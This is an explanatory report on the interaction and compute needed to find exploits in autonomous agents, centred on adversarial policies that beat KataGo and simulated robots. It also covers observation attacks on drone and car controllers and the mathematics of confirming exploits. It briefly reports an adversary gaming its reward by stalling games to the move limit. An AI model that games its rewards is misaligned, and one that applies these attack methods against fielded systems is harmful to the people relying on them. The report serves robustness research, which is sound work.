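# How much interaction an adversary needs to find exploits in autonomous agents

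## What counts as an exploit, as access and as an interaction

An autonomous agent is a machine or program that chooses its own actions from what it senses, such as a Go program, a simulated wrestling robot or a drone that steers itself. Many of these agents run on neural networks that learned by trial and error, and an opponent who trains against such an agent can often find a way to beat it that has little to do with playing well. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) did this to KataGo, a Go program much stronger than any human, in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*. Their attacking program won more than 97 percent of its games against KataGo, even though amateurs can beat the attacking program. It could also run KataGo's network without limit. An armed force facing an enemy's autonomous weapon meets it only when the enemy sends it, perhaps a few times, and may never learn whether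 a trick worked. How much danger the laboratory results imply for a fielded system therefore depends on how much interaction is needed to find a weakness, and researchers count interaction in several ways.

### Policies, self-play and zero-sum games

An agent's policy is the rule it uses to turn observations into actions. Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2019), in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*, define it as a function from the history of observations to a probability distribution over actions. Their agent, OpenAI Five, beat the world champions at the video game Dota 2. Its policy is a neural network with about 159 million adjustable numbers, called weights. In reinforcement learning, the agent acts and receives a reward, for instance +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to make actions that led to reward more likely.

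A game-playing agent also needs an opponent, and the common choice is self-play, in which the agent plays current and older copies of itself. Bansal, Pachocki and colleagues (2017), in *Emergent Complexity via Multi-Agent Competition*, trained simulated humanoid and four-legged robots this way to wrestle, block and take penalty kicks, and they note that self-play always provides an opponent of about the right strength. But the agent practises only against the styles of play that its copies produce. Wang and colleagues add that agents tend to find the easy exploits during self-play and learn to counter them, so any that remain in a strong agent are probably hard to find.

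Most of this research concerns two-player zero-sum games, where one side's gain is the other's loss. Such a game has a value, the average result that each side can guarantee itself however well the other plays. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), John von Neumann first proved in 1928 that this value exists for games written as a table of moves and payoffs. In rock-paper-scissors the value is zero, and a player secures it by choosing among the three moves at random with equal probability.

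### Best response and exploitability

If a rock-paper-scissors player shows rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each, an opponent who always shows paper wins half the rounds, draws a quarter and loses a quarter. With a win scored as +1, a loss as −1 and a draw as 0, that opponent averages +0.25 a round. Always showing rock averages 0, and always showing scissors averages −0.25. Mixing the three cannot do better than the best of them, so always showing paper is the best response, meaning the strategy that does best against this one fixed player.

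Exploitability is how much more a best response wins against an agent than it could win against perfect play. Here that is 0.25 a round, because a best response wins nothing on average against perfect play. In *Approximate Exploitability*, Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020) write the exploitability of a policy π as v* − v(π, b(π)), where v* is the value of the game, b(π) is the best response to π, and v(π, b(π)) is what π earns against that response. For a pair of policies, they average this over both players. A pair that scores zero is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither player can gain by changing only their own policy.

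An exploit is a repeatable way of acting or appearing that makes the agent under attack, the victim, fail where a competent opponent of its own level would not. It can be a poor strategy in general, just as always showing paper loses to anyone who shows scissors. Wang and colleagues therefore test whether their adversary beats KataGo, KataGo beats human amateurs, and a human amateur beats the adversary. A program that beat KataGo by being a better Go player would not pass this test.

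Exploitability doesn't measure how hard an exploit is to find, which matters more on a battlefield. Timbers and colleagues compare a strong chess program that loses to one particularly clever line of play with a program that always resigns. Both are maximally exploitable. The researchers propose instead measuring how much training it takes to learn to beat an agent. By that standard the rock player is weak, because an adversary can find its habit by counting its moves, while KataGo's flaw apparently went unexploited for years although enthusiasts and professionals had played the program since 2019.

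An exact best response is impossible to compute in large games such as Go, which Timbers and colleagues put at about 10^170 decision points. Researchers instead freeze the victim's policy, which makes the victim part of the environment and lets them train an adversary with ordinary single-agent reinforcement learning. In Leduc poker and Liar's Dice, which are small enough to check, best responses that Timbers and colleagues learned with neural networks recovered between 86 and 97 percent of the exact value. *Beyond Reasoning* (2025) applies the same procedure to an agent that plays Liar's Poker. The procedure always gives a lower bound on the victim's exploitability, because a search that finds no exploit may only have been too short.

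### Misreading the scene and misjudging it

Some exploits target perception, so that the victim misreads its situation, as when a drone's software mistakes a decoy for a tank. In *Constrained Black-Box Attacks Against Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025), small changes to the inputs of a team of agents cause its members to identify different enemies as the weakest. According to the survey *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), changes to observations are among the most studied attacks on reinforcement learning agents, and they require the attacker to be able to access the victim's observation channel or infer what passes through it.

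Other exploits target the victim's decisions, so it acts badly even though its input is correct. KataGo receives the whole board as input, but in the games it lost, it typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99 percent until shortly before the end, often until one move before it lost a large group of stones. *Policy Disruption in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) similarly distinguishes adding noise to an agent's observations from influencing the agent solely through strategic interaction.

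One well-known experiment falls between exploits of perception and exploits of decision. In *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) trained adversaries against the simulated robots of Bansal and colleagues. In one game, a runner must get past a blocker. The adversarial blocker never stands up. It lies on the ground in contorted positions and wins 86 percent of episodes, compared with 47 percent for a normal blocker. When the experimenters replaced the runner's view of its opponent with a fixed, typical reading, the runner won 99 percent of the time. The exploit therefore works entirely through what the victim observes, even though the observation is accurate. Whether to call this perception or decision is partly a matter of taste. The practical question for an adversary is whether it has to tamper with a sensor or only has to behave strangely in plain view.

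### Levels of access

Adversaries differ in how close they can get to the victim. The table runs from the closest to the most remote.

| Access | What the adversary can do | Common name |
|---|---|---|
| The weights | Read the network itself and calculate which change of input would most alter its output | White-box |
| The network on any input | Invent a situation, feed it in and read the output | Gray-box, or black-box with queries |
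| Play at will | Start as many engagements as it likes and see the victim's actions | Black-box |
| Real engagements only | Meet the victim when and where its owner deploys it | Black-box |
| Watching | Record how the victim behaves towards others | No-query |
| No contact | Work from similar agents, publications or guesswork | Transfer |

The levels of access are more settled than their names. The American standards agency NIST (2025) reserves "white-box" for an adversary with full knowledge, including the training data, and calls an adversary with the weights but not the training data gray-box. Wang and colleagues use "gray-box" for an adversary that can run the network on any input but can't see the weights, which could count as black-box access with queries under NIST's wording. Their usage suits agents better because it depends on what the adversary can do with the victim rather than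 on what it knows about the victim's training.

The non-profit MITRE keeps catalogues of attack techniques, which show what changes between levels of access. According to MITRE D3FEND's *Full AI Model Access*, an adversary who has the model's weights can build an attack and verify it offline, where the activity is hard to detect. MITRE D3FEND's *AI Model Inference API Access* covers an adversary who sends inputs to an online service and reads the replies. A drone offers strangers no such service, but its adversaries always have access to the physical environment in which it gathers data, the lowest level of access in MITRE ATLAS (2026). MITRE D3FEND's *Physical Environment Access* describes influencing a model by altering the surroundings it senses.

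Two steps down the table weaken the adversary more than the others. The first is losing the ability to run the network on any input. An adversary that can only play can't go straight to a situation that looks promising. It has to steer the victim there move by move, and may fail. The second is being confined to real engagements, where the adversary can't reset and try again and may lose equipment or lives in each attempt. Below that point the order is only approximate, since an adversary could well learn more from watching a hundred engagements than from taking part in three.

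### Steps, queries, engagements and observations

An environment step is one cycle in which the agents observe, each acts, and the situation changes. In a query, the adversary gives the victim one input and reads the output. *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems* (Fan, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) counts every run of the attacked policy as a query, whether the adversary is training or searching for an attack. An engagement is a complete encounter, such as a game, a flight or an attack. A passive observation is a stretch of the victim's behaviour that the adversary records without taking part.

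Papers on reinforcement learning usually report steps, because the algorithm learns from steps, whereas a commander would count engagements. The number of steps per engagement depends on the game, as figures from Berner and colleagues show.

| Game | Steps in one engagement | Engagements in a million steps | Steps in a million engagements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 80 | 12,500 | 80 million |
| Go | 150 | about 6,700 | 150 million |
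| Dota 2 | about 20,000 | 50 | 20 billion |

A million steps of Dota 2 amount to some 38 hours of play. A million games, at about 45 minutes each, would take about 85 years if played one after another.

Gleave and colleagues trained each adversary for 20 million steps, which took around eight hours on four processor cores with eight copies of the game running in parallel. This is little compute for a research laboratory, and they note that it is less than 3 percent of what the victims' own training used. If each bout lasted 500 steps, the cap that Bansal and colleagues set in one test of a wrestling robot, 20 million steps would amount to 40,000 bouts. Because the adversary received its reward only at the end of each bout, it would have learned from about 40,000 results. Each step also showed it how the victim reacted, so a single long engagement can reveal a good deal about behaviour but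 only one bit of information about success.

An adversary can also make more queries than it takes steps. When Wang and colleagues' Go adversary plans a move, it runs the network of its victim, KataGo, on possible future positions, most of which never appear on the board. It may run hundreds of these evaluations for a single move. A count of games played would miss nearly all of these queries.

### Preparing an attack and carrying it out

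An adversary's interaction can take place while it looks for an exploit or during the attack itself. MITRE ATLAS lists the preparation as a separate stage, "AI Attack Staging", which includes training stand-in models and crafting inputs, and describes the offline parts as hard for defenders to counter. The adversary's access may differ sharply between preparation and attack. Wang and colleagues needed KataGo's network to find their exploit, but one of them, a strong Go player, then learned the exploit from game records and used it by hand against a KataGo bot on a public server.

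By contrast, the attack that Fan and colleagues tested needs very little contact with the victim during preparation, but it needs access to the victim's sensor channel throughout execution. The victims were simulated cars and drones whose controllers had learned to respect safety limits. The adversary started from 20 recorded episodes of safe operation (6,000 steps in all), which need not come from the victim, and added 12,000 steps of practice in its own version of the task. From this data it built a substitute controller, a model of how the vehicle moves, and a score that separates the states in the safe recordings from those its own learner reached. It never queried the victim. The attack did better than every rival with the same access in 12 of 15 test conditions. To carry it out, however, the adversary has to read the victim's sensor input at every control step and replace it with a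 slightly altered version, and an enemy in the field would seldom have that access. *Constrained Black-Box Attacks* relaxes this requirement in one of its two settings, where the adversary can alter the inputs but not read them, though it still needs access to the channel.

### Learning the world and learning the opponent

In each step of a contest, the opponent picks an action in the current situation, and then the world moves to a new situation that depends on what both sides did. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Model-based Multi-agent Policy Optimization with Adaptive Opponent-wise Rollouts*, count these two events separately. Their "dynamics sample complexity" is the number of transitions of the world an agent needs to reach a given performance. Their "opponent sample complexity" is the number of times the agent has to obtain an opponent's action in a given situation.

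Only opponent samples require the victim. In Go the rules are public, so the adversary already knows the dynamics and needs only samples of how the victim plays. An air force can likewise learn how its own aircraft fly and how its own jammers perform on its own ranges, for as long as it is willing to pay for fuel. Gleave and colleagues write the next situation, from the adversary's side, as T(s, a, a_v), where s is the current situation, a the adversary's action and a_v the victim's. Even an adversary that knows T perfectly can't predict the next situation, because a_v comes from a policy it cannot see.

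A learned model of the opponent can replace some samples from the real one, but its errors accumulate. Zhang and colleagues derive a bound on the gap between simulated and real results. For one opponent and a simulation k steps long, the errors of the two models contribute k·ε_d + (k+1)·ε_o to the bound, where ε_d is the error of the dynamics model and ε_o that of the opponent model. If both are 0.01, the sum is 0.21 after 10 steps and 2.01 after 100. This is a worst case, and actual errors may grow more slowly. To limit the errors, they use the less accurate opponent models only for the first few steps of a simulation and then query the real opponents. In a navigation task, this matched the performance of always querying the real opponents, with fewer queries, and avoided the losses that came from relying on the models alone.

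The remedy assumes that opponents will respond to imagined situations, which amounts to being able to query their networks on any input. An adversary that meets a drone only in combat doesn't have that access. The world and the opponent are also harder to separate with machines like drones than in board games. How tightly an enemy drone can turn is a fact about the world's dynamics, but an adversary without a similar airframe has to learn it by watching the drone.

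## How exploits against superhuman Go programs were found, and what they cost

The attacks on Go programs grew out of work by Gleave and colleagues on simulated robots. The victims were runners, kickers and wrestlers that Bansal and colleagues had trained for between 680 and 1,360 million steps. Each adversary trained for only 20 million steps. It could sample the victim's actions without limit but had no access to the victim's weights.

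The search took more than the 20 million steps used to train one adversary. The team trained five adversaries against each victim, from different random starting points, for a total of 100 million steps per victim, and tabulated the win rate of the best one. They had also tuned the training settings by hand and tried 100 random combinations of them.

Even so, the attack did not work on every victim. In the sumo game an adversary that falls over loses at once, so instead of lying on the ground as the blocker did, it learned to kneel in the middle of the ring. One victim fell over in 88 percent of bouts while trying to tackle it, but against the other two victims the adversary won only 62 and 45 percent, less than ordinary opponents did. Odd behaviour alone was not enough to win in the sumo and blocking games, where opponents that moved at random or lay limp won less than 1 percent of the time,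 though they won 30 to 50 percent of penalty shootouts.

These robots were clumsy by human standards, and a more capable agent might have been less vulnerable. Wang and colleagues chose KataGo to test this, expecting it to be unusually hard to exploit.

### How KataGo chooses a move

KataGo's network has a policy output, which gives each legal move a probability, and a value output, which estimates the chance of winning from the current position. KataGo can play from the policy output alone, without looking ahead. Wang and colleagues estimated that in this mode it plays at about the level of a top-100 European player.

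Normally it first runs a Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of possible continuations one position at a time. Each addition is called a visit. The search starts at the current position and walks down the tree until it reaches a position that it hasn't yet examined. It runs the network on that position, adds it to the tree and updates the average values of the positions above it. On the way down, whenever it is KataGo's turn in some position x, the search follows the move to the position c with the highest score:

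V(c) + α · P(c) · √(S(x) − 1) / (1 + S(c))

Here V(c) is the average value of the positions examined so far in the branch that starts at c, P(c) is the probability the policy output assigns to the move leading to c, S counts the positions in a branch, and α sets how strongly the search favours moves it has rarely tried. Suppose α is 1 and the branch at x holds 101 positions. A move with value 0.55, probability 0.5 and 60 positions in its branch scores about 0.63. A move with value 0.50, probability 0.2 and 10 positions scores about 0.68, so the search looks there next, although that move has the lower value so far. When the search has used all its visits, the program most often plays the move it has examined most.

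KataGo's search assumes that the opponent will aim for the lowest value for KataGo, and it uses KataGo's own network to judge which replies are likely. This is correct in self-play, where the opponent is another copy of KataGo. More visits make KataGo stronger, and Wang and colleagues estimate that it is superhuman from about 128 visits per move and far better than any human at 4,096.

### Training against a frozen copy

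The attack keeps most of KataGo's own training procedure but replaces self-play with victim-play, in which the adversary repeatedly plays against a frozen copy of KataGo. The adversary learns only from its own moves because the goal is to beat the victim, not imitate it.

The adversary also searches differently. On its own turns, it uses the score given above. On the victim's turns, it runs the victim's network on the imagined position and samples a reply from the policy output, which is the step that requires gray-box access. The search can therefore find moves that work against KataGo even though a beginner would refute them.

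Sampling the victim's replies from its policy output models a player who never looks ahead, so it underestimates a victim that does. Exact modeling would require running the victim's whole search at every victim turn the adversary considers, which multiplies the computation by the victim's number of visits. A rough simulation of that search gave part of the benefit. In five positions where the adversary had made a mistake that lost a winning game against KataGo at a million visits per move, simulating 10 visits of the victim's search led the adversary to the right move in two, 100 visits in three, and 100,000 visits in all five.

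The adversary's network starts from random weights and is small, with about 1 million weights to KataGo's 47 million. At first it loses nearly every game, and it can't learn how to win from losses alone. But it is trained with KataGo's procedure, which also makes it predict details such as which player will end up owning each point on the board, and it can learn to predict those from lost games too.

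The other remedy is a curriculum of opponents. KataGo's developer, David Wu, has released networks from the program's whole training history. The adversary starts against an old, weak network and moves on to a stronger one once it wins more than half its games. The curriculum for the more powerful of the two exploits had 28 stages. It began with a tiny early network playing without search and went through ten later networks, ending with the strongest. The remaining stages gave that network more and more search, up to 131,072 visits per move. In these stages, the adversary had to win 75 percent of its games before moving on.

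### The passing exploit

The first run produced an adversary that beat KataGo, playing without search, in 99.9 percent of games. The run took 20.4 GPU-days, where a GPU-day is one day of computing on one Nvidia V100, a data-centre chip. That is 0.13 percent of the 15,881 GPU-days that Wang and colleagues give as a minimum for training KataGo.

A game of Go ends when both players pass in turn. Under the computer rules used in these games, every stone on the board then counts as alive. The adversary secures one corner and leaves scattered stones in the large area that KataGo controls. A human player would regard these stones as lost, but they stop the area from counting as KataGo's territory. KataGo passes, the adversary passes, and KataGo loses. In a sample of 250 games, KataGo passed and lost 247 times. After its last move, it predicted on average that it would win by about 134 points, although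 it was one pass away from losing by 86.

Some Go players objected that KataGo had only behaved as a polite human would in a game it had already won. The researchers replied that they had turned off KataGo's options for human-style play, and that KataGo had trained under the scoring rules used in these games and received them as an input. The failure was therefore real, but it was shallow. The adversary won only 15 percent of games when KataGo searched with just 8 visits per move, and it lost every game when KataGo was given a hand-written rule against early passing.

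Some exploits need hardly any training when the Go program plays without search. The team wrote a script, modelled on the adversary's behaviour, that places stones at random along the edge of the board. It won 45 percent of its games as White against the same KataGo network. An older network, from about a quarter of the way through KataGo's training, lost every game to a script that played random legal moves.

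### The cyclic exploit

The researchers then added the rule against early passing to KataGo and repeated the attack. The new adversary took 2,223 GPU-days to train, about 14 percent of KataGo's training compute by their estimate. It builds a small group of stones that looks doomed and lets KataGo surround it with a ring of connected stones. Then it slowly encircles the ring and captures it. In one game the team analysed, KataGo could have saved its ring with a simple move at any time until move 189. Wu suspects that the network counts the ring's liberties, the empty points next to a group that keep it from capture, several times as information travels round the loop.

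More search made the original KataGo harder to beat, but the adversary still won most games. It won 97.3 percent of 1,000 games when KataGo used 4,096 visits per move, 82 percent at a million visits, and 72 percent at ten million, which takes over an hour per move on good consumer hardware. The last two figures come from 50 games each, so the true rate at ten million visits could be anywhere from about 58 to 84 percent. The team also picked five positions in which KataGo had one last chance to save the game, and KataGo did not find the right move in any of them, even with a billion visits.

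The exploit emerged late in training. After about 220 million training steps, the adversary reliably beat KataGo without search, using a different method that involved many stones on the verge of capture, but it still won almost no games when KataGo searched with 4,096 visits. It settled on rings at around 270 million steps and struggled against a searching KataGo until nearly 500 million. A team that stopped at 220 million steps, after using several times as much compute as the passing exploit required, could reasonably have concluded that search protects KataGo. At 4,096 visits, the adversary won 65 percent of games after 750 GPU-days of training and 94 percent after the full 1,206.

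Timbers and colleagues developed a similar attack at about the same time. Their method, approximate best response, also trains an adversary like AlphaZero, DeepMind's self-taught program for Go, chess and shogi. It uses the opponent's policy during search and raises the opponent's search budget in stages, but it doesn't step through older versions of the victim. Against a private replica of AlphaZero, it won 90 percent of games when the replica played without search and 65 percent when the replica used 800 visits per move. Nobody has measured the replica against humans, but Wang and colleagues estimate from indirect comparisons that it ranks between roughly 300th in the world and slightly better than the best human. The result matters mainly because it shows the method isn't specific to KataGo.

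*Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) criticises both attacks for requiring so much training and search. Its method, MADRID, needs no training and searches directly for situations in which an agent fails. Finding such a situation is easier than finding an exploit, because the victim may never let the adversary reach it. Wang and colleagues constructed a board position by hand that Black can always win with a simple strategy. KataGo, playing Black against a copy of itself, still loses from that position 40 percent of the time. They note that such a position need not arise in normal play.

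### Counting the games and the evaluations

GPU-days measure computation, not how much an adversary interacts with its victim. Wang and colleagues report how many games each run took, but the number of times the adversary queried KataGo's network while planning has to be estimated.

| | Passing exploit | Cyclic exploit | KataGo's own training |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPU-days | 20.4 | 2,223 | at least 15,881 |
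| Games | 91,800 | 1.01 million | 56.6 million |
| Adversary's moves (estimate) | 12 million | 136 million | – |
| Evaluations of the victim's network while planning (estimate) | 4 billion | 41 billion | – |

The estimate for the cyclic exploit starts from its 545 million training steps. The training program uses each recorded move about four times, which gives about 136 million moves, or 135 per game. The adversary makes 600 visits per move. Roughly half of those visits call the victim's network, according to Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, which gives 300 evaluations per move and about 40,000 per game. The figures for the passing exploit assume games of the same length.

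The true number of fresh evaluations is probably lower, because KataGo stores and reuses results, which Wu says saves 20 to 50 percent of the work. But the estimate leaves out the compute the victim used to choose its moves. That made up most of the compute late in the curriculum, which explains why the cyclic exploit used 14 percent as much compute as KataGo but less than 2 percent as many games.

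Finding an exploit that a person can use in a single game took about a million games, each with tens of thousands of queries to the victim's network. These figures are for one method, which was designed to save computing time rather than games. A method designed to save games might need far fewer.

### What the attack relied on

Every experiment in this line of work had the same laboratory conveniences, which makes them easy to overlook. The researchers could start a new game whenever they liked and run many at once. Both players saw the whole board. After each game, the program calculated the exact score and returned a win or loss to the adversary.

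Training an adversary required supervision even when games were scored exactly. In a later attack by Tseng and colleagues, the adversary learned to prolong games until they reached the move limit, when the program scored the unfinished board. At one stage, 59 percent of games ended this way. Tseng and colleagues began counting such games as losses, and later as worse than losses, and the adversary stopped prolonging them. The researchers could make this change because they saw every game and controlled the reward.

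The researchers also controlled how strong the victim was, which mattered a great deal. In one run, Tseng and colleagues moved the adversary straight from an easier version of the victim to the full version at 64 visits per move. It won 3 percent of its games and showed no sign of improving. More practice against the easier version raised this to only 5 percent. Training worked when they restarted against the full version at 4 visits per move and gradually increased the number. They estimated that the failed attempt wasted 420 GPU-days, about twenty times the total compute used for the passing exploit. An adversary without access to weaker versions of its victim might use its entire budget on games that it loses and learns nothing from.

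The copy of the victim used in training also had to play like the victim in the test games. At first, its settings made it play somewhat differently. Tseng and colleagues found that adversaries then did much better in training than in testing, and in one run higher win rates in training stopped improving test results, so they had to match the settings.

The victim never changed while the adversary trained, which made the search much simpler. Exploits can be specific to one version of a program. As the passing adversary kept training against the newest KataGo network, its win rate against an older, weaker one fell to about 22 percent. The cyclic exploit is less specific, since the adversary that used it also beat other Go programs occasionally without further training, and human players have since used the exploit against several of them.

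Access to the weights helped less than one might expect. Tseng and colleagues tried starting an adversary from a copy of KataGo's own network, so it already played Go very well. Its win rate stayed flat for 50 million training steps, by which point other adversaries had made clear progress. The researchers did not test methods that use the weights to calculate an attack directly.

### Finding new exploits after KataGo's defences

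From December 2022, Wu started 0.08 percent of KataGo's self-play games from ring positions he had picked by hand. By May 2023 the original cyclic adversary won only 6 percent of games against the newest network without search, and none of 400 games at 1,600 visits per move.

Wang and colleagues then trained their adversary further against the improved networks. After another 1,155 GPU-days, it won 47 percent of games at 4,096 visits and 17.5 percent at 100,000. It still won by capturing rings, so the defence had not removed the exploit. Judging the trend by eye, the researchers thought that reaching 90 percent at 4,096 visits might take about 10,000 GPU-days. The original attack had passed that level after 1,206, so the defence had made the exploit take several times more compute to find.

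In a paper revised in January 2025, Tseng and colleagues used the same attack method to test three defences. The first was KataGo's own continued training on ring positions, up to May 2024. The second was nine rounds of training in which the victim learned to beat the latest adversary and a new adversary then learned to beat the victim. The third was a Go program they trained on a vision transformer, in case the flaw came from the convolutional networks that KataGo and similar programs used. Convolutional networks analyse small neighbourhoods of the board and then combine the results.

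| Victim | Exploit | New GPU-days | GPU-days including earlier adversaries | Total as share of victim's compute | Adversary's wins (victim's visits per move) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | Victim gives away two stones | about 1,700 | 1,865 | 6% | 91% (512) |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Ring | 1,098 | 4,476 | 13% | 65% (4,096) |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Larger ring | 293 | 3,671 | 9% | 75% (4,096) |
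| KataGo after nine rounds | Ring around a very small group | 5,114 | 7,337 | 26% | 59% (4,096) |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Ring, with many stones left open to capture | about 1,240 | 1,401 | 5% | 81% (512) |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Ring, after passing on the first moves | 211 | 2,434 | 9% | 91% (512) |
| Vision transformer | Ring in a crowded position | 409 | 2,632 | 467% | 78% (65,536) |

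Every defence failed. The adversaries that beat the defended versions of KataGo used between 5 and 26 percent of the victim's training compute. These shares depend heavily on how much compute the victim's training took, which has little to do with how hard the victim is to exploit. The figure for the transformer is 467 percent because the transformer trained for only 563 GPU-days. Similarly, Tseng and colleagues put the original cyclic adversary at 10 percent of KataGo's compute because they estimate KataGo's training at 21,681 GPU-days instead of 15,881.

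Most adversaries in the table began as copies of earlier ones and inherited their skill, so the new GPU-days better indicate how much compute an experienced adversary needs. The attack on the May 2024 network needed only 293 additional GPU-days, or 0.7 percent of the compute used to train that network. The follow-up attacks still required many games. If the adversary again made about 135 moves per game, this attack took roughly 390,000 games, and the run that used the least compute in the table, at 211 GPU-days, took about 180,000.

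Defending against a known exploit takes much less compute than finding one. Over the nine rounds, the attacks took 5,114 GPU-days, 18 times as many as the defences' 282. KataGo's developer also defended it successfully against two of the new adversaries by adding positions from them to its training. One adversary's win rate fell from 65 percent to 3 percent at 4,096 visits, and the other's from 91 percent to zero at 512. An adversary that reveals its exploit to an owner who can retrain the victim may therefore lose it quickly. But the defences didn't work against close variants, such as a ring of a different shape, that a human amateur would handle in the same way.

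All these compute figures are upper limits. Tseng and colleagues define a victim's robustness as the least compute needed to train an adversary that beats it at a given rate while using no more compute per move than the victim. Nobody can try every training method, so experiments can't rule out an exploit that takes less compute. A failed search doesn't show that a victim is robust, either. One adversary stalled at a 4 percent win rate against the nine-round victim at 4,096 visits, even though another beat the same victim in 42 percent of games at 65,536 visits. The researchers could not predict which runs would stall, but they suspect that the starting point and the order of opponents matter.

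### KataGo since 2024

The newest network that Tseng and colleagues attacked dates from May 2024. *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers* (2025) still lists adversarial policies among KataGo's known weaknesses, but it cites earlier work and runs no new attack. *CheatBench* (2026), which measures whether AI agents cheat at tasks, uses a KataGo network of the same design as the May 2024 network. Its agents start from favourable positions and get at most eight moves, far too few to build and encircle a ring, so *CheatBench* does not test this weakness.

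KataGo has changed more than these tests suggest. According to *Transformers Are Here*, an announcement by the Go analysis service AI Sensei, the project has released transformer networks that analyse games markedly better than their predecessors. The closest evidence on how these might fare comes from a small transformer that Tseng and colleagues trained. Against the original cyclic adversary, which had never played a transformer, it lost 2.5 percent of games at 512 visits. Against an adversary trained to beat it, it lost 78 percent at 65,536 visits. Changing the type of network therefore doesn't remove the flaw by itself. But that transformer wasn't trained on ring positions and used a small fraction of KataGo's training compute, so it is a weak guide to how hard the new networks would be to exploit.

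## What determines the number of interactions

Finding the cyclic exploit took about a million games of Go. Other searches might succeed within a dozen trials, or need more trials than anyone could run. The number depends largely on how often an exploit works, how many alternatives the adversary has to rule out, and how reliably it learns the results.

### A fixed victim as part of the environment

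All of this is easier to calculate if the victim's policy never changes, because the victim is then simply part of the adversary's environment. Gleave and colleagues show why by rewriting the game from the adversary's side. In a given situation s, a fixed victim always chooses among its actions with the same probabilities. The adversary can therefore average over them to get the chance that its own action a leads to the next situation s′:

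T_α(s′ | s, a) = Σ π_v(a_v | s) · T(s′ | s, a, a_v)

Here T gives the probability of each next situation, π_v is the victim's policy, and the sum runs over the victim's possible actions a_v. Suppose a drone that reaches a junction turns left 70 percent of the time and right 30 percent. An ambush on the left catches it 90 percent of the time if it turns left and 10 percent if it turns right. The ambusher can treat the drone's decision as another source of chance, so waiting on the left works 66 percent of the time (0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1).

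The remaining problem is a Markov decision process, the standard setting for single-agent reinforcement learning. *SUB-PLAY* (Ma, Dai and colleagues, 2024) proves the same result for teams, including adversaries that see only part of the situation.

Assuming a fixed victim is fairly realistic. Gleave and colleagues point out that developers of safety-critical systems usually validate a model and then freeze it, so that retraining can't introduce new faults. Ma and colleagues add that a drone may crash if it experiments in flight, and that months or years can pass between a manufacturer's updates.

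### What breaks when the victim changes

Updating the agent puts the adversary in a new environment, as retraining KataGo did. When Gleave and colleagues retrained a simulated robot against the adversary that had beaten it, the robot learned to resist. A second search then found a new adversary that beat the retrained robot by physically getting in its way.

A victim that switches between policies is much harder to learn against. *Learning Markov Games with Adversarial Opponents* (Liu, Wang and Jin, 2022) studies an opponent that picks one of a few fixed policies at random before each engagement. A learner's regret is how much less it earns than the best fixed strategy would have earned over the same engagements. In the worst case, regret after K engagements of H steps each is at least of order min(K, 2^H)/H. Regret can therefore keep growing for a number of engagements that is exponential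 in their length. For 20 steps, 2^H is about a million, and for 30 steps, about a billion.

The same difficulty can arise with a single fixed policy if the victim has memory. For example, a victim might fail only after the adversary has made the right choice between two actions 20 times in a row, and show no reaction before then. The adversary would have to find the one sequence that works out of 2^20, with no feedback along the way. Few real victims are likely to be this hard to exploit. Most of the humanoid robots that Gleave and colleagues attacked had networks with memory, and adversaries still beat several of them after 20 million steps.

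A victim might also adapt to the adversary. Nguyen-Tang and Arora (2024), in *Learning in Markov Games with Adaptive Adversaries*, prove that no learning method can succeed against every victim that remembers all of the adversary's past strategies, because such a victim can base all its later behaviour on the first one. Learning is feasible if the victim responds only to recent strategies, follows a fixed rule, and responds similarly to similar strategies. The adversary's average shortfall per engagement then shrinks with the square root of the number of engagements, so cutting it to a tenth takes a hundred times as many engagements.

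An adversary can also steer a victim that keeps learning by influencing what it learns. In *Analysing the Sample Complexity of Opponent Shaping*, Fung, Wan and colleagues (2024) derive a number of samples that is enough to do this nearly as well as possible. This number grows exponentially with the number of situations and actions in the game. A method that needs fewer samples may exist, but their experiments with matching pennies, a simple guessing game, showed the same exponential growth. The calculations below assume a fixed victim.

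### Confirming an exploit

Suppose an adversary already has a tactic in mind that works with probability p each time. The chance that n independent trials all fail is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5 percent gives

n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

so about 3/p trials give a 95 percent chance of at least one success. For a tactic that works 30 percent of the time, the exact formula gives 9 trials. For one that works 1 percent of the time, it gives 299.

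In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) tested a simulated humanoid that had learned to stand. It fell about once in every 110,000 episodes. At that rate, a tester who picked starting positions at random would need more than 300,000 episodes for a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one fall, which is more episodes than the humanoid's training had used.

One success is weak evidence that a tactic works, however, if the victim sometimes fails anyway. If the victim fails 5 percent of the time whatever the adversary does, a useless tactic has a 37 percent chance of appearing to work at least once in nine trials. If the adversary requires two successes, a tactic that works 30 percent of the time needs 14 trials to have a 95 percent chance of passing, and a useless one still has a 15 percent chance.

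### Finding an exploit among many candidates

Usually the adversary doesn't know which tactic to try. Suppose it has 1,000 candidates, and one works 30 percent of the time while the rest never work. If it picks a candidate at random for each attempt, the attempt succeeds with probability 0.001 × 0.3 = 0.0003, so it needs about 10,000 attempts for a 95 percent chance of success. Going through the list in order helps only a little, since the same chance of success takes nine rounds, or 9,000 attempts.

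| Candidate tactics | Tactics that work 30% of the time | Attempts for a 95% chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | about 10,000 |
| 1,000 | 10 | about 1,000 |
| 100 | 1 | about 1,000 |
| 10 | 1 | 99 |

If prior knowledge cuts the list of candidate tactics to ten, the adversary needs only a hundredth as many interactions, provided that the right tactic is still on the list. If it isn't, no number of attempts will be enough.

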